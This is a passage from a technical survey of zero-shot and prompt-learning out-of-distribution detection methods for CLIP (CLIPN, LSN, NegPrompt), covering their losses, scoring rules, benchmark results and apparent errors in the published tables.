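That lead over MaxLogit doesn't hold for shorter class lists. Li and colleagues tested both on four smaller tasks made by splitting the ImageNet classes, and MaxLogit did better, with an average FPR95 of 11.55% against CLIPN's 13.53%. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) didn't test CLIPN, but in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* they similarly found that MaxLogit fell further behind MCM as the list of ImageNet classes grew. Much of CLIPN's advantage on ImageNet-1k may therefore come from the list having 1,000 names.

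In CLIPN's ablations, agreeing-to-differ had an average AUROC of 91.0% with the binary-opposite loss alone and 93.1% with the semantic-opposite loss added. Replacing the learned vectors with hand-written "no" phrases gave 91.5%, still well above MaxLogit's 88.8%, and did slightly better than the learned vectors on Textures. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the trained encoder, with the learned vectors adding a little. Wang and colleagues did not try learning the vectors while keeping the "no" encoder frozen, which is closer to what later methods do.

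Results also vary a good deal between training runs. xmed-lab, the group that released CLIPN's code, lists three runs of a slightly improved version that adds an average of the learned "no" prompts. Their FPR95 was 26.0%, 29.6% and 32.8%, with an average of 29.46%. On Textures alone, it ranged from 34.73% to 45.12%.

### Zero-shot, with millions of captions

CLIPN counts as zero-shot because it uses no ID images, but unlike MCM, it trains on millions of captioned pictures. A general web collection almost certainly includes plants, landscapes and interiors like those in the OOD sets. Unlike a method that trains only on ID images, CLIPN therefore learns how "no" prompts should match such pictures, even though nobody labels them as outliers.

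Training CLIPN takes less time and memory than training all of CLIP, because only the "no" encoder needs gradients. For a batch of 16 images with the large ViT-L/14 model, Wang and colleagues measured 0.24 seconds and 6.6 GB of memory per step, compared with 0.58 seconds and 18.9 GB for all of CLIP. They trained on four RTX 3090 graphics cards. In use, the second encoder adds almost no computation or storage, because it runs once for each class name and the detector stores the results. For 1,000 classes, the detector stores about half a million extra numbers.

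Still, comparing CLIPN with training all of CLIP is generous to CLIPN. Li and colleagues object that CLIPN relies on a large outside dataset, takes a lot of computation to train and adds parameters, while their NegPrompt reached a lower average FPR95 of 23.01% without outside data. Nie and colleagues say their own method, LSN, matches CLIPN with less computation. LSN's average FPR95 was 30.22%, which is 0.88 points lower than CLIPN's, but CLIPN's own runs differ by much more than that. LSN also needed 64 labelled images per class, or 64,000 in all, while CLIPN does not need this labelled data.

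Miyai and colleagues concede that CLIPN's training is heavy but argue that the trained model works across a wide range of domains. A user who replaces "cat" with "rabbit" only has to run the new name through both text encoders, without collecting photos or training again. The training computation per class list therefore becomes small when the same model is used for many lists.

That reply depends on the encoder working well for those other lists. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIPN with agreeing-to-differ on several of them. The figures are AUROC scores.

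| ID classes | Outliers | MCM | CLIPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 ImageNet classes | Two sets chosen to be hard to tell from ImageNet | 63.72% | 82.51% |
| 500 ImageNet classes | The other 500, many closely related to an ID class | 74.32% | 77.08% |
| 91 animals in camera-trap photos | 90 other animals and empty scenes | 76.42% | 61.60% |
| 31 building and land-use types in satellite images | 31 other types | 52.80% | 55.89% |

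The 82.51% was the best result of the nine methods on those outliers, and is good evidence that CLIPN helps with outliers that resemble ImageNet classes. But CLIPN did much worse than MCM on the camera-trap photos, and was barely better than guessing on the satellite images. Wang and colleagues had warned that CLIPN might not work on specialised images such as satellite and medical ones.

The decision rule may explain the camera-trap result. Without extra training, CLIP classified only 8% to 15% of the ID photos correctly. When it mistakes one species for another, "no" plus the wrong name correctly describes the photo, so a good match with that prompt counts towards rejecting an ID image. If so, a better "no" encoder would not fix the problem, because the error starts with CLIP's classification. Training on labelled ID photos did not solve detection either. NegPrompt classified over 36% of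 the ID photos correctly, but its AUROC was 57.62%.

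## LSN: separate negative prompts for each class

In LSN, short for "Learn to Say No", Nie and colleagues keep both of CLIP's encoders frozen and train only context vectors, as CoOp does, on labelled photos of the ID classes. LSN doesn't use CLIPN's second encoder or its millions of captions. Each class has its own negative prompts, so a detector for cats, dogs and horses learns one set for "not cat", one for "not dog" and one for "not horse".

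### Features that separate cats from horses

A classifier only needs features that tell its own classes apart. Pointed ears separate cats from horses, so a classifier trained on those two can learn that pointed ears mean "cat". Tigers have similar ears, so it will also label a tiger as a cat. To reject the tiger, the model needs a fuller description of a cat, such as the shape of its face as well as its ears, but classification training doesn't require the model to learn one.

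Nie and colleagues look for the missing features by training a negative classifier for each class. The negative classifier for cats should respond weakly to cats and strongly to every other class, so it has to learn features that the other classes share and cats lack. In their toy example, each image is a collection of shapes. The ordinary classifier recognises class 1 by one shape and accepts an outlier that contains it. The negative classifier responds to a different shape, which appears in classes 2 and 3 but never in class 1. The outlier contains that shape too, so the negative classifier marks it as "not class 1", which lowers the outlier's score.

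The toy example works because the outlier contains the right shape, but a real outlier may not. Suppose the negative classifier for cats learns to detect a long muzzle, which dogs and horses have. It will respond weakly to a tiger, whose face is short like a cat's, and the training data contains no tigers to correct the mistake. Training on more classes should help, because "not cat" then has to cover more kinds of object.

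Nie and colleagues criticise an earlier method, RPL, for building its negatives from features learned by classifying ID images. They argue that LSN avoids this weakness because CLIP was trained much more broadly, so its image vectors already contain features that distinguish tigers. This is a reasonable defence of the image vectors, but the ID photos still determine which image features a negative prompt picks out.

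He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models*, object that negative prompts often cover a broad range of features, some overlapping or misleading. Their method starts with narrower negative prompts written by a language model, such as "a photo of a wolf, which has no striped fur", and then adjusts the text vectors by training. That prompt helps distinguish wolves from tigers when both are ID classes, but it gives no direct information about an animal outside the ID classes.

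### Training the negative prompts

LSN's positive prompts share one context across all classes, but Nie and colleagues train three separate negative prompts for each class. Each negative prompt has 16 context vectors followed by the class name. This adds up to 24,576 learned parameters per class, or about 24.6 million for 1,000 classes, compared with 8,192 in total for a shared CoOp context of the same length.

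Let $n_c$ be the similarity between an image and the negative prompt for class c. For a training photo of class y, LSN computes

$$p^-_y = \frac{e^{(1-n_y)/\tau}}{\sum_{c} e^{(1-n_c)/\tau}} = \frac{e^{-n_y/\tau}}{\sum_{c} e^{-n_c/\tau}}$$

The two forms are equal because the factor $e^{1/\tau}$ appears in every term and cancels. The negative loss is $-\log p^-_y$, which is CoOp's loss with the sign of every similarity reversed.

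Each photo therefore trains all the negative prompts at once. Training on a cat photo lowers its similarity to "not cat" and raises its similarity to "not dog" and "not horse". In the same way, photos of dogs and horses, the other ID classes, act as outliers for "not cat". Suppose a cat photo has a similarity of 0.10 to "not cat" and 0.30 to each of the other two prompts. At the training temperature of 0.05, $p^-$ for "cat" is 1/(1 + 2e⁻⁴), or 0.965, and the loss is 0.036. If all three similarities were 0.30, the loss would be 1.10.

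The loss depends only on differences between the similarities, so a cat photo has to match "not dog" better than "not cat", but it doesn't have to match "not dog" well.

A second loss, the semantic orthogonality loss, stops the three prompts for a class from converging on the same features. With $t_c^i$ as the text vector of the i-th negative prompt for class c, it is

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \sum_{c} \sum_{i<j} \left| \cos\left(t_c^i, t_c^j\right) \right|$$

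This term is zero when the three vectors for each class are at right angles to one another. Nie and colleagues multiply it by 0.1 and add it to the negative loss. In a test with 100 ImageNet classes as ID, removing the term raised the average FPR95 from 8.56% to 10.73%. Most of the increase came from Textures, where FPR95 rose from 8.26% to 14.47%.

### Scoring an image

At test time, LSN computes one softmax over the positive prompts and another over the negative prompts. The score is the MCM score minus the smallest probability in the negative softmax:

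$$S(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{s_c/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}} - \min_c \frac{e^{n_c/\tau'}}{\sum_j e^{n_j/\tau'}}$$

The temperatures are 1 for the positive prompts and 5 for the negative ones. An ID photo should match one negative prompt much worse than the rest, which makes the second term small and the score high. An outlier should match all the negative prompts about equally, so the second term is close to its maximum of 1/K for K classes.

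In the running example, the cat photo keeps its negative similarities of 0.10 to "not cat" and 0.30 to both "not dog" and "not horse". The tiger photo has 0.28 to all three prompts. The fluffy dog that looks rather like a cat has 0.22 to "not cat", 0.20 to "not dog" and 0.30 to "not horse".

| Photo | MCM at τ = 1 | Smallest negative probability | LSN score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (ID) | 0.3491 | 0.3245 | 0.0246 |
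| Fluffy dog (ID) | 0.3444 | 0.3307 | 0.0137 |
| Tiger (OOD) | 0.3434 | 0.3333 | 0.0101 |

The gap between the cat and the tiger grows from about 0.006 to 0.014. The gap between the dog and the tiger, which matters more for setting a threshold, grows from 0.001 to 0.004.

At these high temperatures, the score is approximately

$$S \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{s_{\max} - \bar{s}}{\tau} + \frac{\bar{n} - n_{\min}}{\tau'}\right)$$

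where $\bar{n}$ is the average of the negative similarities. The first part comes from the earlier approximation of MCM, and the second measures how far the worst negative prompt falls below the average. The temperatures give a gap among the negatives one fifth of the weight of an equal gap among the positives. Nie and colleagues justify the difference by the training temperatures, 0.01 and 0.05, which are in the same ratio.

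Unlike CLIPN, LSN doesn't compare "cat" with "not cat" directly. The two parts of its score can also depend on different classes. For example, an image whose best-fitting positive prompt is "cat" can get a high score because "not horse" fits it badly.

The muzzle problem would arise here if a tiger matched "not cat" poorly. If its similarity to that prompt were 0.15 and the other two similarities were 0.30, its score would be 0.0167. Any threshold that accepted the fluffy dog would then also accept the tiger.

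The paper doesn't specify how to combine each class's three negative prompts. Its formulas for the loss and the score use only one negative vector per class. Averaging the three similarities and taking the lowest would both be natural choices, but they can rank images differently because averaging reduces the effect of a single prompt that fits an image badly.

### What the negative prompts add

Nie and colleagues tested LSN with two ways of learning prompts: CoOp and its follow-up, CoCoOp. CoCoOp also trains a small network that computes a vector from each image and adds it to all the context vectors. These are the average FPR95 figures over the four usual OOD sets, with 100 or all 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID:

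| Method | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 32.58% | 43.55% |
| CoOp | 13.58% | 38.83% |
| CoOp + LSN | 10.49% | 31.97% |
| CoCoOp | 14.86% | 38.63% |
| CoCoOp + LSN | 8.56% | 30.22% |

With 100 classes, LSN improves on MCM by 24 percentage points. Nearly 18 of those points come from learning the positive prompts. The other 6 come from the negative prompts, which still remove 42% of the errors that CoCoOp leaves. LSN also beats NPOS (12.40%), which fine-tunes CLIP on all the training images and generates artificial outliers.

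Extra positive prompts did not produce the same gain. Learning three positive prompts instead of one gave 15.21%, slightly worse than CoCoOp's 14.86%, and learning a separate positive context for every class gave 16.61%. The gain from negative prompts therefore doesn't come simply from training more parameters.

Used alone, the negative prompts are the weaker detector, with an average FPR95 of 21.94%. They beat the positive prompts only on Textures, by 15.88% to 18.27%, and accept about twice as many outliers from SUN and Places. Yet the combination beats both on all four sets, so the two kinds of prompt must make different mistakes. (An ablation labelled "w/o positive prompts" gives 14.58% instead of 21.94%. It probably keeps the hand-written positive prompt and drops only the learned one.)

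With 1,000 classes, LSN performs about as well as CLIPN. Its FPR95 is slightly better, but its AUROC is slightly lower, at 92.96% against 93.10%. LSN's FPR95 is better than CLIPN's on iNaturalist and Textures and worse on SUN and Places.

LSN's advantage over MCM shrinks with 1,000 ID classes, although Nie and colleagues describe the method as robust to the number of classes. Its FPR95 is about a quarter of MCM's with 10, 20 and 100 classes, but 69% of MCM's with 1,000. This may be partly because they trained LSN on 64 images per class for 1,000 classes, compared with 128 per class for 100.

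CIFAR-100 is a better test of whether LSN can distinguish similar classes, such as cats and tigers, than the plants, scenes and textures in these OOD sets. Nie and colleagues used 20 of its classes as ID and the other 80 as outliers, in five different splits. One split has leopards and lions as ID classes and tigers among the outliers. Adding LSN to CoCoOp lowered the average FPR95 from 69.38% to 51.27%, which means it still accepted about half of the outliers. AUROC rose only from 85.03% to 86.32%.

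### Why one shared negative prompt fails

Positive prompts work well with a single context for all classes, but negative prompts trained the same way do not. Nie and colleagues tested the two kinds separately, using CoCoOp and 100 ID classes. The figures are average FPR95.

| Prompts used alone | Separate contexts | Shared context | Separate contexts, no class name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 16.61% | 14.86% | 23.22% |
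| Negative | 21.94% | 81.27% | 22.48% |

A detector that scored images at random would accept 95% of outliers at this threshold, so an FPR95 of 81.27% is close to useless. Removing the class name raises FPR95 by 6.6 percentage points for positive prompts but hardly changes it for negative prompts with separate contexts.

Nie and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information the class name provides. The word "cat" already carries most of the information needed to match a photo of a cat, so a positive context only has to adapt it to the dataset. The word doesn't supply the many varied features that show something is not a cat. The context vectors of a negative prompt must therefore contain those features, which differ from class to class.

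The failure could also have a simpler cause. With a shared context, "not cat" and "not dog" differ only in the class name, and the loss requires every cat photo to match the text containing "dog" better than the text containing "cat". The context would have to reverse CLIP's normal ranking of nouns for all 100 classes at once, which is roughly what the English word "not" fails to do. Separate contexts can override the noun or make it irrelevant. The ablation figures fit both explanations.

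Either way, the 81.27% applies only to LSN's loss and score, and a shared negative prompt trained differently might work. LSN itself needs a separate context for each class, so it has no trained negative prompt for a class that a user adds later.

### Comparison with DualCoOp

Before LSN, *DualCoOp* (Sun, Hu and Saenko, 2022) learned a positive and a negative prompt for each class from labelled images, to recognise several objects in one picture. It predicts that a cat is present if the positive prompt for "cat" fits the picture better than the negative one. Its probability that the cat is present has the same form as $1 - p^{\text{no}}$ in CLIPN, so each negative prompt acts as a threshold for its own class, whereas in LSN the negative prompts compete only with one another.

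Because of this difference, a shared negative context has an easier task in DualCoOp than in LSN. It only has to make "not cat" fit cat photos worse than "cat" does, and doesn't have to reverse the order of "cat" and "dog". DualCoOp learns a separate pair of contexts for each class when some labels are missing from the training images, but shares one pair among all classes to recognise unseen ones.

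DualCoOp trains the positive and negative prompts together, while LSN trains them separately. Nie and colleagues argue that joint training makes the negative prompts hard to learn and produces false negative responses, where the negative prompt matches an object that is present. They cite the follow-up paper, DualCoOp++ (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which marks such a response in DualCoOp's output for a picture that contains a dog.

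Nie and colleagues also compared LSN with DualCoOp on OOD detection, using 100 ImageNet classes and a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. Average FPR95 was 41.21% for MCM, 23.47% for DualCoOp and 19.70% for LSN. DualCoOp did better on Textures, with 17.18% against LSN's 20.72%. LSN's overall advantage is modest, and separate training may not be the cause, because the two methods also differ in their losses and in the number of negative prompts.

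Later work on recognising several objects casts doubt on learning negative prompts through CLIP's text encoder, as LSN and DualCoOp both do. In *Rethinking Prompting Strategies for Multi-Label Recognition with Partial Annotations*, Rawlekar, Bhatnagar and Ahuja (2024) questioned whether the encoder helps with negative prompts, since it learned from captions that seldom mention absent objects. They replaced DualCoOp's negative prompt with a vector trained directly in the space that images and texts share, bypassing the encoder, and this version outperformed DualCoOp. When they instead replaced the positive prompt and kept the negative one, the result was worse than a simple classifier that used no text.

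Rawlekar and colleagues did not test OOD detection, but their results fit LSN's ablation, in which the class name hardly mattered. If a negative prompt works without the class name or the encoder, LSN could learn each negative as a single vector of 512 numbers instead of a context of 8,192, though Nie and colleagues did not try this.

### The images and computation it needs

Nie and colleagues report that LSN takes twice as long as CoOp to train and to run. The extra running time should be avoidable when LSN uses CoOp prompts, because these are the same for every image and a detector can store their text vectors. CoCoOp prompts change with each image, so the text encoder has to process them every time. However, in the results above, LSN's FPR95 is about two percentage points higher with CoOp than with CoCoOp.

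The need for labelled photos is harder to avoid. CoOp usually uses at most 16 per class, but Nie and colleagues found that negative prompts perform poorly with small training sets and improve faster than positive prompts as the sets grow. They therefore used 64 to 128 images per class. Even larger sets brought little further benefit, which they attribute to the small number of learned parameters. That explanation is hard to accept for the full ImageNet list, where the negative contexts alone contain 24.6 million parameters.

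With fewer images, LSN can do worse than using no negative prompts. In *Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested LSN on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the four usual OOD sets. The figures are average FPR95.

| Images per class | CoOp | LoCoOp | LSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.38% | 34.94% | 51.47% |
| 16 | 35.09% | 29.47% | 39.58% |

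LoCoOp learns only positive prompts and uses background regions of the ID photos as stand-ins for outliers. Yu and colleagues say they combined LSN with LoCoOp. If so, adding the negative prompts raised FPR95 by 10 points with 16 images per class. However, the ID accuracy they list for LSN exactly matches CoOp's, so the positive prompts may have come from CoOp instead, and the increase would then be about 4.5 points. Bo Han co-wrote both their paper and the original LSN paper, so the poor result is unlikely to be due to unfamiliarity with the method.

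## NegPrompt: negative prompts shared by all classes

NegPrompt replaces LSN's separate contexts for each class with two negative contexts that all classes share. Each context is a template that becomes a negative prompt for cats when followed by the word "cat", and for dogs when followed by "dog". With 16 vectors in each template, NegPrompt learns 16,384 numbers for its negatives, however many classes there are.

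A shared negative context was almost useless in LSN. *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites LSN as evidence that a shared negative prompt cannot capture the variety of negative features. Yet Li and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 23.01% for NegPrompt, so sharing alone can't explain why the shared context failed in LSN. NegPrompt trains and scores its negative prompts differently from LSN.

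### Training in two stages

Li and colleagues first use ordinary CoOp to train one positive context of 16 vectors for all classes, with 16 images per class and 100 passes through the data. They then freeze this context, copy it into both negative templates and train only the templates. This second stage lasts 10 passes according to the main text and 15 according to the appendix. CLIP's encoders stay frozen throughout. The CLIP model is an open ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, as in CLIPN.

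Because of the copying, "not cat" starts out as the same vector as "cat" and matches cat photos just as well. It becomes negative only through the training losses.

### Negatives in the denominator

Let $s_k$ be the similarity between an image and the positive prompt for class k, and $n_{l,k}$ its similarity to the negative prompt made from template l and the same class name. With K classes and p templates, the score is

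$$S(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau} + \sum_{l=1}^{p}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{n_{l,j}/\tau}}$$

This is the MCM score with the negative prompts added to the denominator. With 1,000 classes and two negative templates, the softmax is taken over 1,000 positive and 2,000 negative prompts, but the score is the highest probability among the positive prompts only. An image that matches any negative prompt better than the best-matching class name therefore gets a low score.

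The three photos from earlier illustrate this, with just one negative template for simplicity. Their similarities to the positive prompts are the same as before, and their similarities to the negative prompts are invented.

| Photo | "not cat" | "not dog" | "not horse" | MCM, τ = 0.01 | NegPrompt, τ = 0.01 | NegPrompt, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (ID) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.178 |
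| Fluffy dog (ID) | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.176 |
| Tiger (OOD) | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.976 | 0.267 | 0.172 |

At a temperature of 0.01, the tiger's score is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁵ + e¹ + 2e⁻⁶), or 0.267. Nearly all of the drop comes from the term e¹, because the tiger's similarity to "not cat" is 0.01 higher than its similarity to "cat". The fluffy dog's resemblance to a cat still lowers its score, but the dog now ranks above the tiger, which it did not under MCM at this temperature. At a temperature of 1, the order is the same and the scores are close together. Li and colleagues don't state their scoring temperature, but they say they follow MCM, which normally uses 1.

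The negatives also give the score a reference level, which MCM lacks. If all the cat photo's positive similarities fall by 0.20 while its negative similarities stay the same, its NegPrompt score drops almost to zero.

NegPrompt's score needs every negative prompt to match every ID photo worse than the photo's own class name does, so the prompts shouldn't be literal negations. "Not a horse" is true of every cat photo, so a prompt with that meaning should match cats well. Such a match would increase the score's denominator and make the cat photo look less in-distribution. LSN and CLIPN, by contrast, are designed so that "not horse" matches a cat photo.

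The negative prompts do not change which class is most probable, because they enlarge the denominator equally for all classes. Li and colleagues accordingly report the same ImageNet accuracy, 72.1%, for NegPrompt and CoOp, compared with 67.0% for MCM and CLIPN, neither of which trains on ImageNet photos.

### The three losses

The negative-image separation loss is the only one that uses photos. It applies a softmax to the negative similarities alone and compares the resulting probabilities with a uniform distribution. With $q_{l,k}$ as the probability of the negative prompt from template l and class k, the loss for one training photo is

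$$L_{\text{NIS}} = -\frac{1}{pK}\sum_{l,k}\log q_{l,k}, \qquad q_{l,k} = \frac{e^{n_{l,k}/\tau}}{\sum_{m,j} e^{n_{m,j}/\tau}}$$

It is lowest when the photo matches all the negative prompts equally well.

The negative-positive distance loss keeps each negative prompt close to the positive prompt of the same class. If $t_k$ is the text vector of the positive prompt for class k and $t^-_{l,k}$ that of a negative prompt, it is

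$$L_{\text{NPD}} = -\frac{1}{pK}\sum_{l,k}\cos\left(t^-_{l,k},\, t_k\right)$$

Li and colleagues include it because a negative prompt could otherwise end up far from all images, including outliers, and never cause any to be rejected. They want the negative prompts to lie just outside the region that each class occupies.

The negative-negative distance loss is the average cosine similarity between different negative prompts for the same class:

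$$L_{\text{NND}} = \frac{1}{Kp(p-1)}\sum_{k}\sum_{l}\sum_{m \neq l}\cos\left(t^-_{l,k},\, t^-_{m,k}\right)$$

Minimising it moves "not cat" from one template away from "not cat" from the other. LSN's similar loss is lowest when the vectors are at right angles, while this one keeps falling until they point in opposite directions. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{NIS}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{NPD}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{NND}}$$

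If both negative templates start as exact copies of the positive prompt, all three losses give them the same update at every step, so they should remain identical. Even the loss meant to separate them can't push identical templates apart, because the gradient of cosine similarity is zero at its maximum. The paper doesn't explain what separates them. Small rounding errors could make them differ slightly, after which the loss would push them further apart, or the code might add random noise at the start.

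### What the separation loss does

According to Li and colleagues, the separation loss drives the negative prompts away from ID images. The formula doesn't require this. With $\bar{n}$ as the average of the negative similarities, it can be rewritten as

$$L_{\text{NIS}} = \log\sum_{l,k} e^{n_{l,k}/\tau} - \frac{\bar{n}}{\tau}$$

The loss depends only on how unequal the negative similarities are. If they all rise by 0.05, both terms rise by 0.05/τ and the loss stays the same.

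The cat photo shows why that matters. These are its loss and its score for several sets of negative similarities, again with one template and a temperature of 0.01:

| "not cat", "not dog", "not horse" | Separation loss | Score of the cat photo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.24, 0.22 (copy of the positive prompts) | 4.67 | 0.499 |
| 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 | 3.35 | 0.990 |
| 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 | 3.35 | 0.496 |
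| 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.997 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.250 |

The last two rows both reach the lowest possible loss, log 3. When the cat photo's similarity to each negative prompt is 0.20, it is not mistaken for out-of-distribution. At 0.30, its score is 0.250 because three negative prompts match it as well as "cat" does.

The loss borrows its idea from Outlier Exposure, an earlier method that trains a classifier to spread its probability evenly over the ID classes for outliers. An even spread is enough for that method because its detection score is the largest of those probabilities. NegPrompt's score compares the negative prompts with the positive ones, so it also depends on how high the negatives score.

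The derivative of the loss with respect to each negative similarity is $(q_{l,k} - 1/pK)/\tau$, which is positive for prompts with more than an equal share of the probability and negative for the rest. On a cat photo, "not cat" starts with 99.7% of the probability, so training lowers its similarity and raises the other two. With 2,000 negative prompts, the increase is spread over nearly all of them and is tiny for each. The main effect is to weaken the match between a photo and the negative prompts for its own class and for classes that look similar.

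This probably explains why a shared template can work here when it failed in LSN. LSN's loss requires a shared context to reverse CLIP's usual ranking of nouns, while NegPrompt's loss only requires the template to even out the similarities. The similarities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.30 that suited LSN in the earlier example would give a separation loss of 7.36, far worse than the starting point. A template could satisfy the separation loss completely by making the class name irrelevant, since all its negative prompts would then map to the same vector. The negative-positive distance loss discourages this by keeping "not cat" close to "cat".

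Neither of these two losses moves the negatives as a group away from ID photos. The separation loss ignores their level, and the distance loss holds them near positive prompts that fit ID photos well. Nevertheless, the trained prompts do end up in useful positions. Li and colleagues measured each image's highest similarity to any positive prompt and to any negative prompt, and averaged these over each dataset:

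| Images | Best positive prompt | Best negative prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 0.281 | 0.241 | +0.040 |
| iNaturalist | 0.234 | 0.274 | −0.040 |
| SUN | 0.223 | 0.247 | −0.024 |
| Places | 0.224 | 0.265 | −0.041 |
| Textures | 0.219 | 0.253 | −0.034 |

The negative prompts started as copies of the positive ones, so the two columns of similarities can also be read as before and after training. For ID photos the best match fell by 0.040, as expected if training mainly weakens the match with a photo's own class. For outliers the best match rose by 0.024 to 0.041, which evening out the similarities on ID photos doesn't obviously explain. The templates may have become less specific to their class names and moved closer to images in general, a shift that would not increase the separation loss. For ID photos, the weaker match with their own class would outweigh this general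 rise in similarity. Outliers had no good class match to weaken, so their best match would rise.

If that is right, the negative prompts act less like "not cat" and "not dog" than like a general description of a picture, which an image matches less well than its correct ID class name but better than a wrong one. This would fit LSN's results, where removing the class name from the negative prompts hardly mattered. Testing NegPrompt's templates without class names would check this directly, but Li and colleagues did not do so.

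They also plotted the vectors for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, using three templates. The negative prompts lay outside the ID images with outliers scattered among them, an arrangement they describe as a fence. Such plots distort distances, so the measured similarities are better evidence, though they are only averages. SUN has the smallest gap among the outlier sets but the second-lowest FPR95, because errors depend on how widely the images vary around the average.

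Extra texts in the denominator can help even when they aren't trained to be negative. *FA* (2025) keeps the hand-written prompt for each class frozen and gives it three times the normal weight in the denominator, while training a second, positive prompt to score higher. With 16 images per class and an MCM-style score, its average FPR95 was 29.07%, compared with 37.89% for CoOp. Unlike NegPrompt, FA changes the positive prompts, so this comparison doesn't show how much of NegPrompt's gain comes from competition alone.

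### Results on the usual four outlier sets

In 2024, NegPrompt had the best results on all four sets among the methods that Li and colleagues compared. These are the FPR95 figures with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID, for NegPrompt and two methods that learn only positive prompts:

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 29.81% | 40.83% | 40.11% | 45.00% | 38.94% (printed as 51.68%) | 91.78% |
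| LoCoOp | 16.05% | 23.44% | 32.87% | 42.28% | 28.66% | 93.52% |
| NegPrompt | 6.32% | 22.89% | 27.60% | 35.21% | 23.01% | 94.81% |

CoOp's printed average is wrong, because the four figures beside it average 38.94%. An error in one of the four is unlikely, since that figure would have to be about 51 percentage points higher to produce the printed average. Other tests of CoOp also support the lower average, with 35.09% from Yu and colleagues and 37.89% from *FA*. The printed average would also mean that CoOp does worse with all the classes than with images from a tenth of them, for which the same table gives 45.28%.

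The mistake affects one of the paper's main claims. Li and colleagues write that NegPrompt reduces FPR95 by about 28 points compared with CoOp. The correct reduction is 15.9 points. That is still large, and it is the most relevant comparison in the table, because NegPrompt's positive prompts come from CoOp and only the negatives are new. (The table also gives MCM's FPR95 on SUN as 34.59% instead of 37.59%, but its average is correct.)

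NegPrompt beats LoCoOp by 5.7 points on average, but the margin varies widely. It is nearly 10 points on the plant photos of iNaturalist and about half a point on SUN. NegPrompt beats CLIPN by 8.1 points in a comparison where both methods used a CLIP model trained on the same data. These figures may not be easy to reproduce, since Yu and colleagues got an average FPR95 of 37.34% when they ran NegPrompt with 16 images per class.

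### Four splits of ImageNet

Plants and textures look little like most ImageNet classes, so Li and colleagues also ran four "hard" tests that take both ID images and outliers from ImageNet. Three of the splits come from earlier work, and Li and colleagues added the fourth. The figures are FPR95, and MaxLogit again uses the highest raw similarity as its score.

| ID classes | OOD classes | MCM | MaxLogit | CoOp | LoCoOp | NegPrompt |
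|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-1: 116 kinds of dog | 166 non-animals | 9.17% | 0.49% | 6.78% | 6.29% | 0.62% |
| Split-2: 30 hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals | 56.40% | 8.69% | 50.76% | 61.09% | 7.60% |
| Split-3: 151 common classes | 164 common classes | 33.05% | 34.34% | 33.89% | 27.79% | 22.89% |
| Split-4: first 100 classes | remaining 900 classes | 4.73% | 2.66% | 5.11% | 41.44% (probably 4.14%) | 1.60% |
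| Average | | 25.83% | 11.55% | 24.14% | 34.15% (probably 24.83%) | 8.18% |

NegPrompt has the lowest average, but Split-1 and Split-4 are not very hard. Even MCM, which needs no training, accepts fewer than 10% of their outliers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these tests give better results than the full benchmark, and attribute this to the smaller number of ID classes.

Split-2 is closer to the cats-and-tigers problem. NegPrompt gets 7.60% there, compared with 50.76% for CoOp and 8.69% for MaxLogit, which needs no training. Dropping the softmax over the class names, which penalises photos of breeds that resemble others on the list, would therefore achieve most of this improvement over CoOp. The clearest evidence for the negative prompts comes from Split-3, where NegPrompt beats MaxLogit by 11 points and LoCoOp, the next best method, by 5.

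LoCoOp's result on Split-4 contains another error. Its FPR95 is 41.44% and its AUROC is 98.83%, and no detector can have both. At the FPR95 threshold, 5% of ID images fall below the line and, in this case, 41.44% of OOD images lie above it. Now take one ID image and one OOD image at random. The chance of drawing a rejected ID image and an accepted OOD image is 0.05 × 0.4144, or 2.07%, and in every such pair the OOD image has the higher score. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the ID image scores higher, so it can be at most 97.93%. In general,

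$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - 0.05 \times \text{FPR95}$$

By the same formula, an AUROC of 98.83% allows an FPR95 of at most 23.4%.

The most likely cause is a misplaced decimal point, which would make the true FPR95 4.14%. That would be close to the results of other methods on this split. CLIPN has the same AUROC of 98.83% and an FPR95 of 4.68%, while MCM has an AUROC of 98.72% and an FPR95 of 4.73%. The printed average of 34.15% includes the wrong figure.

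With the correction, NegPrompt's lead over LoCoOp shrinks from 39.8 points to 2.5 on Split-4, and from 26.0 to 16.7 on average. LoCoOp is 10 points worse than CoOp on average in the printed table, but the two are about equal with the corrected figure. NegPrompt's closest competitor is MaxLogit, 3.4 points behind.

### Training time

Training on an NVIDIA V100 graphics card took 341 minutes for CoOp, 443 for NegPrompt and 475 for LoCoOp. NegPrompt's time is only 7% lower than LoCoOp's, though Li and colleagues describe it as much lower. NegPrompt took 102 minutes longer than CoOp, which is about what its short second stage should take, since each pass sends two negative prompts per class through the text encoder.

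Running the detector on ImageNet and Textures took 3 minutes with either CoOp or NegPrompt and 20 minutes with LoCoOp. As with CLIPN, the detector can store its text vectors, and the 2,000 negative vectors add about a million numbers to storage.

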